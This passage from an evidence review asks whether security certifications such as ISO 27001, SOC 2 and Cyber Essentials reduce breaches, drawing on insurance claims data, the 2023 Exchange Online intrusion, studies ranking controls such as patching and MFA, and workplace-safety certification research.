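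Liu also interviewed 36 people, including accounting firm partners, internal auditors and regulators. They described two ways an audit could help. An auditor who finds a weakness in the accounting system may alert the company to a similar one elsewhere, and a company that expects scrutiny has a reason to strengthen its controls beforehand. In the published version, Liu (2025) says the inspections identified problems in how auditors tested information technology, and again finds significantly fewer breaches among clients of auditors who improved.

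These results make it more plausible that a SOC 2 examination could reduce breaches, since accountants carry out both kinds of audit and test some of the same controls, such as who can access a system. But all the companies Liu studied had an audit, so the study measured what happened when the auditor improved and had no unaudited companies for comparison. The law also required these audits, and a public regulator, the PCAOB, inspected the auditors' work. The PCAOB does not inspect SOC 2 examinations, and a company that buys a SOC 2 report has much more freedom to choose what the accountant examines.

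Only about a quarter of the breaches involved outside hacking or malware, the kind many buyers of cloud services have in mind. The others included lost laptops, records sent to the wrong person and misuse by staff. Liu's estimates therefore apply to breaches in general and are weaker evidence about attacks by skilled intruders.

### Certified firms and the largest breaches

A certification body might advertise that no certified firm appears on a list of the largest breaches. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of comparable firms are certified. If 3% are certified and certification has no effect, a list of 20 breached firms has a 54% chance of containing no certified firm. If 24% are certified, which is the share of large British businesses that say they adhere to ISO 27001, the chance is only 0.4%.

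The second figure would be good evidence that certified firms differ from others, but not that certification caused the difference. Lists of the largest breaches usually rank them by the number of people affected, so consumer businesses with huge customer databases dominate. Certification is most common among technology firms that sell to other businesses. A fair comparison would need certified and uncertified firms that held similar amounts of personal data.

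A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the main areas of ISO 27001 relevant to preventing breaches. A collection of breaches can reveal common weaknesses, but it cannot give a breach rate without data on how many comparable organisations are certified. For instance, if 5 of the 40 organisations (12.5%) were certified, that would suggest certified organisations were breached less often than others if 24% of comparable organisations held a certificate, but more often if only 3% did.

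### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

The opposite argument is that certification is worthless because certified firms suffer breaches. Microsoft's cloud services, for example, had ISO 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and STAR entries when hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations, in May and June 2023. The hackers got into the accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

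The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and private-sector experts, investigated the intrusion and published its report in 2024. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to produce tokens, digital passes that show a user has already logged in. With the key, the hackers could forge tokens and didn't need anyone's password or second login factor. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let Exchange Online accept tokens signed with it too.

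The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft used to replace these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It did not automate the process, so the old key still worked in 2023. The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft, after noticing unusual access to its mail in logs for which Microsoft charged extra.

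A breach at one certified firm tells us almost nothing about whether certified firms have fewer breaches. Suppose certification cuts a firm's yearly risk from 10% to 5%. Among 1,000 certified firms, about 50 would still have a breach each year. Journalists could name those firms, but not the roughly 50 others that avoided a breach because they were certified.

The intrusion does show that a company can keep its certificates while an important control lapses. Annex A of ISO 27001 covers cryptographic key management, and Microsoft went through audits during the two years when it was not replacing these keys. It is unclear whether any auditor examined them. The key belonged to the system for personal accounts, so it may have been outside the scope of the audits that Exchange Online's customers relied on. An auditor working from samples could also have checked other keys and found nothing wrong.

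The Board also found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, such as regular automatic key replacement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all held ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, so a customer comparing their certificates could not have told that Microsoft's keys were less well protected.

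## Does a short list of technical controls do better?

There are good reasons to expect a short list of specific controls to prevent more of the common attacks than a broad management standard, but the evidence is thin. The most widely quoted evidence is an insurance statistic whose underlying data nobody has published. The list examined here is Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five technical controls, which leaves companies much less choice than SOC 2 or ISO 27001. For example, organisations that took part in DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describe having to install security patches within 14 days, whereas a company under SOC 2 can set its own deadline.

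### Why there are only five controls

The scheme began with investigations by CESG, a forerunner of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), into attacks on several large organisations. Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that the attackers were capable but used fairly ordinary techniques, and that at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

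Industry experts suggested many more controls, but officials kept the original five. NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials* (2025) explains that officials judged each suggestion against a single threat, an attack from the internet by someone using publicly known tools. They also considered that every addition would make the scheme harder and more expensive to join.

DSIT states that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted attacks, although the UK government's overview page for businesses, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, says it helps against "almost all cyber threats". The scheme's list of controls also omits backups, which help a firm recover from ransomware. When a parliamentary question in April 2026 proposed adding them to match insurers' standards, the minister replied by describing talks with insurers and brokers about good security habits (Narayan, 2026, *Cybersecurity*).

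For a basic certificate, which lasts one year, a board member signs off the company's answers and an assessor reviews them. Only 1.1% of applicants fail, according to the NCSC. Many firms probably fix their problems before they apply, but at this level nobody tests whether the answers are true. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, told DSIT's evaluators that it already met about 90% of the requirements when it first assessed itself. When it moved up to Cyber Essentials Plus, the hands-on tests found more problems, which it could then fix.

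### The test on 200 vulnerabilities

Such and colleagues tested the five controls on paper, in work reported in 2015 and 2019. They randomly selected 200 vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) from a public list of about ten thousand. They worked out which flaws would affect four hypothetical firms and whether the controls would help. According to the summary in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, 137 of the flaws affected at least one firm, and the controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those.

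DSIT says the controls fully mitigated 69% of the flaws (about 95), partly mitigated 29% (about 40) and did not mitigate 1.5% (about 2). Elsewhere in the same evaluation, it says the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities, which seems to be the same result with partial mitigation counted as full.

The test also assumed that firms install patches promptly. A patch removes the flaw it was written for, so a firm that installs every patch on time is safe from most known flaws almost by definition. Real firms often fall behind, and the result doesn't show how much protection they lose by patching late.

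Another problem is that attackers prefer flaws that let them into many systems for little effort, and they only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, as *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* points out. If 1,000 flaws affect a firm, attackers use 50 of them, and the controls block 985, then anywhere from none to all of the 15 remaining flaws might be among those 50. The controls would therefore stop between 70% and 100% of the flaws that attackers use.

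A follow-up, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), deals with this second problem by studying real attacks, including a set of ransomware incidents. It finds that the controls can stop the ransomware attacks at their initial stages. This is better evidence that the list contains the right controls, because criminals chose the attack methods. But the finding is still a judgement about what would have happened if the victims had applied the controls properly, which a certificate doesn't guarantee.

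### The insurance figure

British officials usually defend the scheme by saying that certified organisations make far fewer cyber insurance claims. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put the reduction at 60% for small and medium-sized firms, and its *Annual Review 2023* (2023) put it at 80%, citing "Insurers' data". By October 2024 the figure was 92%. Clark cited it in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech she gave as cyber security minister, and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

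Anne W says the data come from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, but does not name the company. IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, names the insurer as American International Group UK on its page *Cyber Liability Insurance*. DSIT says the 80% figure, based on 2022 claims, compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. Officials have not described the comparison behind the 92% figure in as much detail.

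If the certified group consists of organisations with the free policy, the figure is no evidence about large companies. The policy is only for British organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and have certified their whole organisation. According to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), the number of certificates issued in the year to June 2026 was equivalent to 52% of the number of large employers, but only 7.4% of the number of small firms and 1.4% of the number with fewer than ten staff. Small firms rarely certify, so those that do may well have been safer beforehand.

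Certified firms also receive their insurance free, while an uncertified firm with the same policy presumably paid for it, perhaps because it expected to need it. A firm with free cover might forget about it, or claim on a larger policy elsewhere because the free one pays out no more than £25,000. Any of these differences would make certified firms claim less often than uncertified ones, even if certification prevented no attacks.

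No official statement of the 92% figure mentions adjusting for size, sector or earlier security. Officials have not published the number of policyholders or claims in each group, the definition of a claim, or the period the figure covers. In an earlier written answer, republished on the website Parallel Parliament, the government said it did not know how many payouts the insurance scheme made each year, because the insurance was a commercial arrangement between IASME and certified organisations.

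The missing counts matter because claims may be rare. Suppose 10,000 certified firms made 8 claims in a year. If 1,000 uncertified firms made 2 claims, the certified firms' rate would be 60% lower. With 4 claims from the uncertified firms it would be 80% lower, and with 10 it would be 92% lower. In this invented example, eight more claims by uncertified firms account for the whole rise in the official figure, with no change among certified firms. The real numbers may be much larger, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the scheme has become more effective.

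Still, it is hard to attribute a 92% gap entirely to certified firms having been more careful to begin with. The gap means uncertified firms claim 12.5 times as often. For carelessness alone to explain this, it would have to make a claim 12.5 times as likely, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless. A combination of causes is easier to believe. If firms with free cover were only a fifth as likely to claim after the same incident, a 2.5-fold difference in risk would be enough. The figure is therefore some evidence that certified firms suffer fewer costly incidents, but we can't tell from it how much of the difference is due to certification.

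The government lacks the data to investigate this more directly. A parliamentary question in December 2025 asked how many organisations had reported cyber incidents in the past year and how many had adopted Cyber Essentials beforehand. The minister answered that the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*). He then repeated the 92% figure. There were 54,678 live certificates at the time, enough for a large study if someone matched them with incident reports.

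### The 2024 evaluation

Clark also told her audience about an independent evaluation that the government published that day. Pye Tait Consulting, a research company, had surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. The evaluation relied mainly on opinions. It did not compare how often the two groups suffered successful attacks, on the grounds that attacks may be infrequent and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them.

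Pye Tait asked the certified organisations to rate, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have implemented each control without the scheme. The average answers ranged from 8.4 for secure configuration, access control and security updates to 9.2 for firewalls. If these answers are accurate, certification could have added little. DSIT suggests that these organisations may have been more security-minded from the start, or may overestimate what they would have done without the scheme.

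Other evidence supports the second explanation for at least some firms. According to the NCSC, about 30% of the sole traders and small organisations that gained certificates said they were implementing the controls for the first time. About half of the 33 certified organisations that Pye Tait interviewed said the process had revealed weaknesses. One large company said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would otherwise have been watching. Finding them was an improvement, even if the company's answer on a ten-point scale might not have shown it.

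The survey's comparison between certified and uncertified organisations is less helpful, because nearly everyone was confident.

| Answer | Current or lapsed certificate | Never certified |
|---|---|---|
| Confident of protection against a common, unsophisticated attack | 97% | 92% |
| Confident that they consistently take steps to reduce risk | 97% | 94% |
| Agree that the whole organisation takes security seriously | 96% | 94% |
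| Average concern about a successful attack in the next year (1 to 10) | 5.8 | 3.7 |

DSIT attributes the high confidence of uncertified organisations to a likely overconfidence bias. That may be right, but certified organisations could be overconfident too. Among them, 82% say they are confident that the controls protect them, a figure Clark quoted in her speech. If confidence is a poor guide to security in uncertified organisations, this figure is weak support for the scheme.

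The samples were also collected differently. Certification bodies, which earn money from the scheme, passed the survey on to their own customers, and nobody knows how many received it. Most of the uncertified organisations answered by telephone, and only 6% of those contacted took part.

The survey allows a rough comparison with ISO 27001. Among 53 organisations that used ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. This is possible because ISO 27001 lets organisations omit controls, and they sometimes have good reasons to. The NCSC accepts that large organisations sometimes can't implement a particular control, and now offers them another route to certification if they can show that alternative safeguards resist the same attacks.

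The sample was small, so the 42% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The other 58% did not necessarily meet all five controls, since many may not have known what Cyber Essentials requires. But the result suggests that an ISO 27001 certificate is not a reliable sign that a company has the basic protections in place, and a buyer who cares about those would learn more from a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate.

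Selection may be a smaller problem for Cyber Essentials than for a scheme that firms join mainly to improve their security. When certified organisations were asked their main reason for first certifying, 35% named a contract requirement, 17% a customer requirement and 16% a desire to improve their security. A firm that certifies because a contract requires it was not necessarily unusually careful before, though it may have been more exposed to attacks. Earlier research that DSIT cites found that 50% of certified organisations had noticed someone targeting them in the past year, compared with 24% of those never certified. Certified firms could notice more attacks and still make fewer insurance claims if the controls stop attacks before they cause losses, or if certified firms detect a larger share of attacks.

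### When a large firm requires certification

A company that requires all its partners to get certified removes much of the selection problem, because careless partners have to take part as well as careful ones. St James's Place, a British financial services company, required Cyber Essentials Plus certification from the more than 2,800 independent businesses that give financial advice under its name. More than 1,600 of them certified within six months.

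Matthew Smith, the company's head of cyber security, said in an interview published by IASME that security incidents among the partners had fallen by around 80% since 2023. He attributed the fall to the controls and practices the partners had adopted through the scheme. This is the most encouraging result for certification itself, because it concerns incidents rather than insurance claims and covers businesses that had little choice about joining.

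But St James's Place has not published the number of incidents or how it defines one, and it had no comparison group. It also gave the partners training, webinars and briefings while they were getting certified. If staff learned to recognise fraudulent emails at those events, incidents would have fallen even without the certificate. The company may also have begun the programme after an unusually bad year, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

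It is also unclear whether other companies have had the same experience. Clark said that organisations that require their suppliers and other outside partners to be certified have fewer incidents involving them. But in the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certified organisations said they had noticed fewer incidents since they began using Cyber Essentials to manage supplier risks. Another 35% had noticed no reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

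St James's Place may already have the records for a better test. More than 1,600 partners certified in the first six months, which left up to 1,200 to certify later. If incidents fell first among the early group, the training that both groups received at the same time could not explain the difference. Partners who certified early may have been more careful, so the company would need to compare each group with its own earlier record. The next large company to impose such a requirement could avoid this problem by choosing at random which partners certify first.

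## Which controls reduce incidents, and does a yes-or-no list capture them?

The two practices that researchers have most consistently linked to fewer incidents are exposing few systems to the internet and installing security patches quickly. A yes-or-no list captures both poorly, because firms that give the same answer can differ widely in how many systems they protect and how fast they act.

Expert opinion doesn't produce a ranking of controls. In *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021) asked 30 security practitioners to rate 20 widely recommended controls. A majority rated each control effective, and no control was a top choice for more than seven of them.

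The review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* tried to rank controls from records of incidents instead. It covered 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities. It included only studies that used real systems facing real attackers, tested security controls or procedures, and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. The last rule excluded, for example, tests of whether an antivirus program recognises a particular piece of malware.

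Woods and Seymour extracted 128 variables from these studies, each with a figure for how it related to incidents. They could not average the figures because the studies defined both controls and incidents differently. Insurers mostly counted claims, which involve a loss, while academics often counted infected devices, which a security team may clean up before any harm occurs. Woods and Seymour therefore grouped similar variables and looked for controls that ranked near the top in several studies.

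### Exposed systems and slow patches

The strongest predictor of incidents was an organisation's attack surface, everything an intruder could try to get in through. Much of this comes with size. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

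A firm can reduce the rest by hardening its systems, which means closing connections it doesn't need and replacing weak default settings. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, reports the largest figure for hardening. The table lists it with other large differences in the review, including several from Coalition, a cyber insurer, and one from Bitsight, which sells security ratings.

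| Data from | Firms with this weakness | Incidents compared with other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh McLennan | No tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 times as likely to have a claim |
| Marsh McLennan | No management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 times |
| Coalition | "End-of-life" software, which its maker no longer patches | 3.69 times |
| Coalition | Email on their own Microsoft Exchange servers (large firms) | 3.6 times |
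| Coalition | Fortinet remote-access devices exposed to the internet | 3 times |
| Bitsight | Pulse Secure remote-access software | 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware |

Patching speed was the second most consistent predictor. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that it predicted claims better than any other technical variable. In the study behind Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, patching speed ranked second to Bitsight's own overall rating, which includes patching speed. It ranked second again when Marsh McLennan used another company's scans.

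Researchers obtained many of these results by scanning firms from the outside, which favours controls that a scanner can detect. Scans don't detect backups or staff habits, so their absence from the top of the ranking is not evidence that they are useless. But attackers also start from the outside, and they first try the systems that a scanner can detect.

Newer claims data confirm that exposed systems matter. Coalition's figures for 2025, reported in Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026), cover more than 100,000 policyholders. Firms whose virtual private network (VPN), a common remote-access tool, had a login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident, and firms that exposed remote desktop software were three to eight times as likely. *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), from At-Bay,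 another cyber insurer, shows that attackers got in through VPNs in 73% of ransomware attacks with a known entry point in 2025, up from 38% in 2023. Firm size could account for part of these gaps, because larger firms may be more likely to run such equipment and attackers target them more anyway.

Exposure and patching are partly separate problems. In *Calibrating Secure by Design With the Risks Faced by Small Businesses*, Seymour and Woods (2025) looked at more than 90,000 American firms and found that software vulnerabilities made up only 15% of their security issues. They consider insecure settings the more pressing problem. But some issues do far more damage than others, and software exploits started 38% of the ransomware attacks in Coalition's 2025 data.

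### What the figure for hardening measures

Marsh McLennan matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and reported incidents, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question it calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = chance of a claim if the firm answered no ÷ chance of a claim if it answered yes

The 5.58 comes from a question about whether a firm's tools automatically enforce its chosen settings and reapply them when something changes, which is narrower than "hardening" suggests. Of the firms that answered, 96% said yes, so they are being compared with only the 4% that said no.

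Suppose 1,000 firms answered, and 20 of the 960 that said yes to hardening had a claim. Five claims among the other 40 firms would give a ratio of 6, but two claims would give 2.4, below the ratio for managing administrator rights. The firms that said no may also have been badly run in other ways. Marsh tested each control on its own, so the ratio for hardening includes the effect of anything else those firms lacked.

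A high ratio also doesn't mean that promoting the control would prevent many incidents. If a share s of firms already has a control with ratio r, and the whole difference is due to the control, then extending it to every firm would cut claims by

(1 − s)(r − 1) ÷ [1 + (1 − s)(r − 1)]

The last column of the next table applies this formula to Marsh's figures.

| Control | Signal strength | Firms that have it | Fall in claims if all had it |
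|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on devices | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Seven-day target for patching high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Seven-day target for patching critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

These percentages are too high to use as forecasts because the ratios are unlikely to be wholly causal and the effects overlap. But they show that the control with the highest ratio would add the least to a checklist, because almost every firm in the sample could already tick that box.

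The two patching rows also suggest that the ratios partly measure how well run a firm is. A quick target for fixing high-severity flaws goes with a bigger difference in claims than a quick target for critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A firm that aims to fix not only critical flaws but also high-severity ones within a week is probably careful about other things too.

### Why a second login factor looks both excellent and weak

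Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that MFA reduces the risk of account compromise by 99.22%. But Marsh's ratio for MFA was only 1.44, the lowest of the eleven controls that Woods and Seymour compared.

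Meyer and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample and confirmed 1,525 compromises among accounts with MFA and 15,195 among accounts without it. To account for compromises the specialists had not seen, the team estimated that they had caught about 2.6% of the cases with MFA and 0.2% of those without, and divided each count by that share. This gave totals of roughly 59,000 and 7.1 million, or 0.0079% and 1.0071% of the accounts in each group.

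The confirmed counts differ by a factor of ten, and most of the remaining difference comes from the adjustment. If the reviewers had caught the same share of cases in both groups, the estimated reduction would be about 91%. But a separate test supports the higher figure. Among 7,861 accounts with MFA whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use, MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66% of the time, and Microsoft's dedicated app about 1%.

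MFA's last place among eleven is also less damning than it sounds, because the other ten had the strongest results in a questionnaire with hundreds of questions. Marsh's main table lists only those ten, and Marsh reported MFA separately to explain why such a well-known control was missing.

The two studies also measure different things. A ratio of 1.44 means that firms with MFA had about 31% fewer claims. If stolen logins cause 31% of claims at firms without MFA, then MFA that prevented all of those claims would produce a ratio of about 1.44, because it would not prevent claims caused by unpatched software or a supplier's breach. That share is plausible, since 27% of the ransomware attacks in Coalition's 2025 data started with compromised credentials. MFA could therefore stop nearly all attacks that use stolen logins and still have a modest effect on total claims.

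Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may also lose some of the benefit by leaving some accounts without MFA. If a firm has 500 accounts, each with a 1% chance of compromise without MFA and a 0.01% chance with it, the firm is 99% likely to lose at least one account when none have MFA. The chance falls to 5% if all 500 have it, but only to 42% if the firm misses 50 of them. Marsh's results fit this explanation, because the ratio of 1.44 is for firms that required MFA in all three situations it asked about: remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data. Investigators on the Ransomware Advisory Board of NetDiligence, a cyber risk company, reported in early 2026 that attackers routinely get around MFA when a firm leaves weaker login methods switched on.

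Another possible explanation is that Marsh's clients face stronger attackers. Google found in 2019 that extra login checks on consumer accounts stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Marsh's clients may include more large organisations that skilled attackers target.

The last possible explanation is a selection effect. Considered individually, MFA for administrator accounts had a ratio of 0.85 and MFA for sensitive data had 0.84, so firms with these protections had slightly more claims. MFA is very unlikely to attract attacks, so either the difference is due to chance or the firms that adopted it were already at higher risk. Insurers had also begun to require controls such as MFA before they would sell cover, which gave even careless firms a reason to adopt it. Nobody can separate these explanations with the published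 data, but the difference between accounts and claims could explain most of the puzzle without any of them.

### Firms that give the same answer

Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Patching speed, for instance, measures how well a firm patches, which nearly every firm does to some extent.

Most of Marsh's clients now have the basic controls, so its later research can compare how they use them. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), 91% use endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches computers for signs of an intrusion, and MFA is close to universal. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links each 25-point increase in the percentage of staff computers running EDR to a 10% lower likelihood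 of a breach. If these reductions compound, a firm that covers every computer has a 27% lower risk than one that covers a quarter of them, though both can truthfully answer that they use EDR. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other kinds of MFA.

These differences are real but fairly small. In the 2023 study, firms with any advanced security software on their devices were about 55% less likely to have a claim than firms with none. The two studies aren't directly comparable, and together they don't show that implementation matters more than presence. Marsh's researchers are more cautious on this point than Woods and Seymour. In Insurance Portal's *Cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks*, they write that quality "may be as important as the presence of controls themselves".

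Firms' answers about patching can differ widely from what they do. Between Marsh's two reports, the share of firms with a target for patching critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Yet Verizon's annual study of data breaches, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of critical vulnerabilities in 2025, down 12 percentage points from the year before. The samples are different, and Verizon counted only flaws that attackers were known to be using, but asking firms whether they had a target would not have revealed the decline.

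At-Bay draws a similar lesson from Akira, a criminal group behind more than 40% of its ransomware claims in 2025. About 60% of the victims had a leading EDR product, but only those that also had specialists monitoring it day and night avoided full encryption of their files. At-Bay sells this kind of monitoring, and its evidence is weaker than it looks. If 91% of its customers had EDR, as in Marsh's sample, a 60% share among victims would suggest that EDR helps. At-Bay also points out that two-thirds of the attacks came at night or at weekends, but that is a smaller share than the roughly three-quarters of all hours that fall outside a 40-hour working week.

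The ranking had changed somewhat by Marsh's 2025 analysis. Hardening still came first, followed by EDR, monitoring, staff training and incident planning. Patching and managing administrator rights were not in the top five. Firms that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. This is surprising, because rehearsals mainly help after an attack has succeeded. Marsh suggests that rehearsals lead firms to fix other weaknesses. Better-run firms may also be more likely to rehearse.

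### The case against requiring specific controls

Woods and Seymour doubt that governments would reduce risk much by requiring specific controls, because the same control can be strong in one firm and weak in another. They contrast security with vaccination, where every patient gets the same dose of the same product. A rule to patch every flaw within a fixed number of days would waste effort, since attackers never exploit most flaws. Limiting the rule to severe flaws would not solve this, because the usual severity scores are a poor guide to which flaws attackers will exploit. Marsh's 2025 research also found that firms gained less from relying on these scores alone, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025).

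Woods and Seymour would rather governments supplied better information, following the example of the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. This US government list of flaws that attackers are already using helps firms decide what to patch first.

The evidence does not fully support the argument against requirements, because the 18 studies tested controls and the review does not compare firms that had to adopt a control with firms that were free to choose. Several of the strongest predictors are also yes-or-no facts, such as whether a firm runs end-of-life software or leaves remote desktop open to the internet. An assessor can check for open remote desktop with a scan. A buyer would learn more from a checklist of such facts than from asking whether the firm has a patching policy.

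Woods has worked at Coalition since January 2023, according to The Org's directory entry *Daniel Woods*. He and Seymour submitted the review that August and declared no potential conflict of interest. Coalition sells security services as well as insurance, and its claims report supplied several of the review's largest figures. The connection to Coalition probably didn't decide the ranking, since hardening and patching also did well in other companies' data, and firms can do both without buying a special product. A bigger problem is that the industry studies often omit details of their methods, so outsiders can't check whether company size or sector explains the results.

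### Has AI made fast patching more valuable?

Fast patching has probably become more valuable, but it is not clear how much of the change is due to AI. Verizon's 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploitation was the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19-year history.

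Whether patching or MFA looks more urgent depends partly on whose cases one counts. Rapid7, a security company that investigates intrusions, reports in its *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) that attackers got in through accounts without MFA in 43.9% of its 2025 cases and through exploited flaws in 24.6%.

CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to firms falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI, though they expect new models to make exploitation worse. Their data end before Anthropic introduced Mythos, an AI model with strong hacking abilities. theCUBE Research's *Verizon's 2026 DBIR and the Gap Between Risk and Response* argues that the main danger from such models is the extra work for security teams, which already faced 50% more critical vulnerabilities in Verizon's latest data. More flaws make it harder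 to patch everything quickly, so knowing which ones attackers are using becomes more important.

Attackers are also moving faster. Rapid7 found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its entry in the government's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. A firm that always patches on the seventh day would now patch more than half of these flaws after they were listed, up from less than half before, but it would give the same answer to a checklist question about patching within a week.

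## What do schemes with better incident records show?

The best evidence that certification can reduce harm comes from workplace safety. American employers must report injuries when the government surveys them, whether or not they hold a certificate, so researchers can compare certified and uncertified workplaces over time. Disclosure laws allow a similar comparison of breaches at American hospitals, but the results are mixed. The payment card industry and South Korea have both run large security schemes for years, but their headline figures don't show whether the schemes prevent breaches.

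These schemes differ in how hard they press organisations to join.

| Scheme | Must organisations take part? | Who checks them? |
|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 (workplace safety) | No | An outside certification body |
| Meaningful use (US hospital records) | No, but the government paid hospitals that did | Mainly the hospital itself |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | Yes, under contracts with banks | An outside assessor, or the merchant itself if it is small |
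| ISMS and ISMS-P (South Korea) | Yes, by law, for large internet and telecoms companies | Auditors under a government agency |

A compulsory scheme reduces selection effects, much as St James's Place's requirement for its partners did. But if every large firm must join, researchers have no similar firms outside the scheme to compare them with. Paying hospitals to meet requirements causes a different problem, since a hospital may claim to meet them in order to get the money.

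### Workplace injuries

OHSAS 18001, later replaced by ISO 45001, was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO 27001, it was a management system standard, so a workplace needed a process for finding and reducing hazards but didn't have to reach any particular injury rate.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. According to *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast by the certification company LRQA about an earlier version of the study, the bureau surveys nearly 230,000 workplaces a year, and ten certification bodies supplied the name, address and certification date of every American workplace they had certified, just over 1,300 in all. Both sets of records describe individual workplaces, so an injury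 at an uncertified factory doesn't count against a certified one with the same owner.

Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. In the earlier version, each additional injury or illness reduced the odds that a workplace would certify within the next two years by 21%, and each case serious enough to cause lost working time reduced them by 36%. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified workplaces would therefore have made certification look effective even if it had no effect.

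To deal with this, the researchers first paired each certified workplace with an uncertified one that had a similar chance of certifying, estimated from its recorded characteristics. This is called propensity score matching. They then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, as Liu did with breaches among the clients of newly inspected auditors. This second method, difference-in-differences, cancels out any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, even one that nobody measured.

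Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. BSI, another certification company, reports in *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* that the estimate is based on roughly 300 certified workplaces. BSI's title is too strong, because a factory might hire a better safety manager who both reduces injuries and applies for a certificate, and the estimated effect of certification would then include all of the improvement.

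*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that certified safety systems reduced accidents in Denmark. It compared 805 workplaces that adopted these systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. The adopters had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents two years before certification and a 15% lower risk three years after it, so the gap barely changed. The confidence intervals (about 2% to 24% lower before certification and 3% to 25% lower after) are wide enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. But it also found no reduction in all reportable accidents.

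Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the early difference. Safer workplaces may choose certification, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the audit. In the second case, the scheme could prevent accidents even though nothing changes after certification. Selection seems more likely to explain most of the difference, because two years is a long time to prepare, and ISO 27001 certification typically takes less.

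Whether safer or less safe organisations seek certification also varies between countries. Two smaller Spanish studies mentioned in LRQA's podcast found that organisations seeking certification had worse accident rates than others.

### How far injuries resemble attacks

The American result shows that a standard can reduce harm without requiring a particular level of performance. This is encouraging for ISO 27001, which works in much the same way. But the result may not fully carry over to security, because attackers search for the one unpatched server, while workplace accidents involve no adversary looking for gaps in protection.

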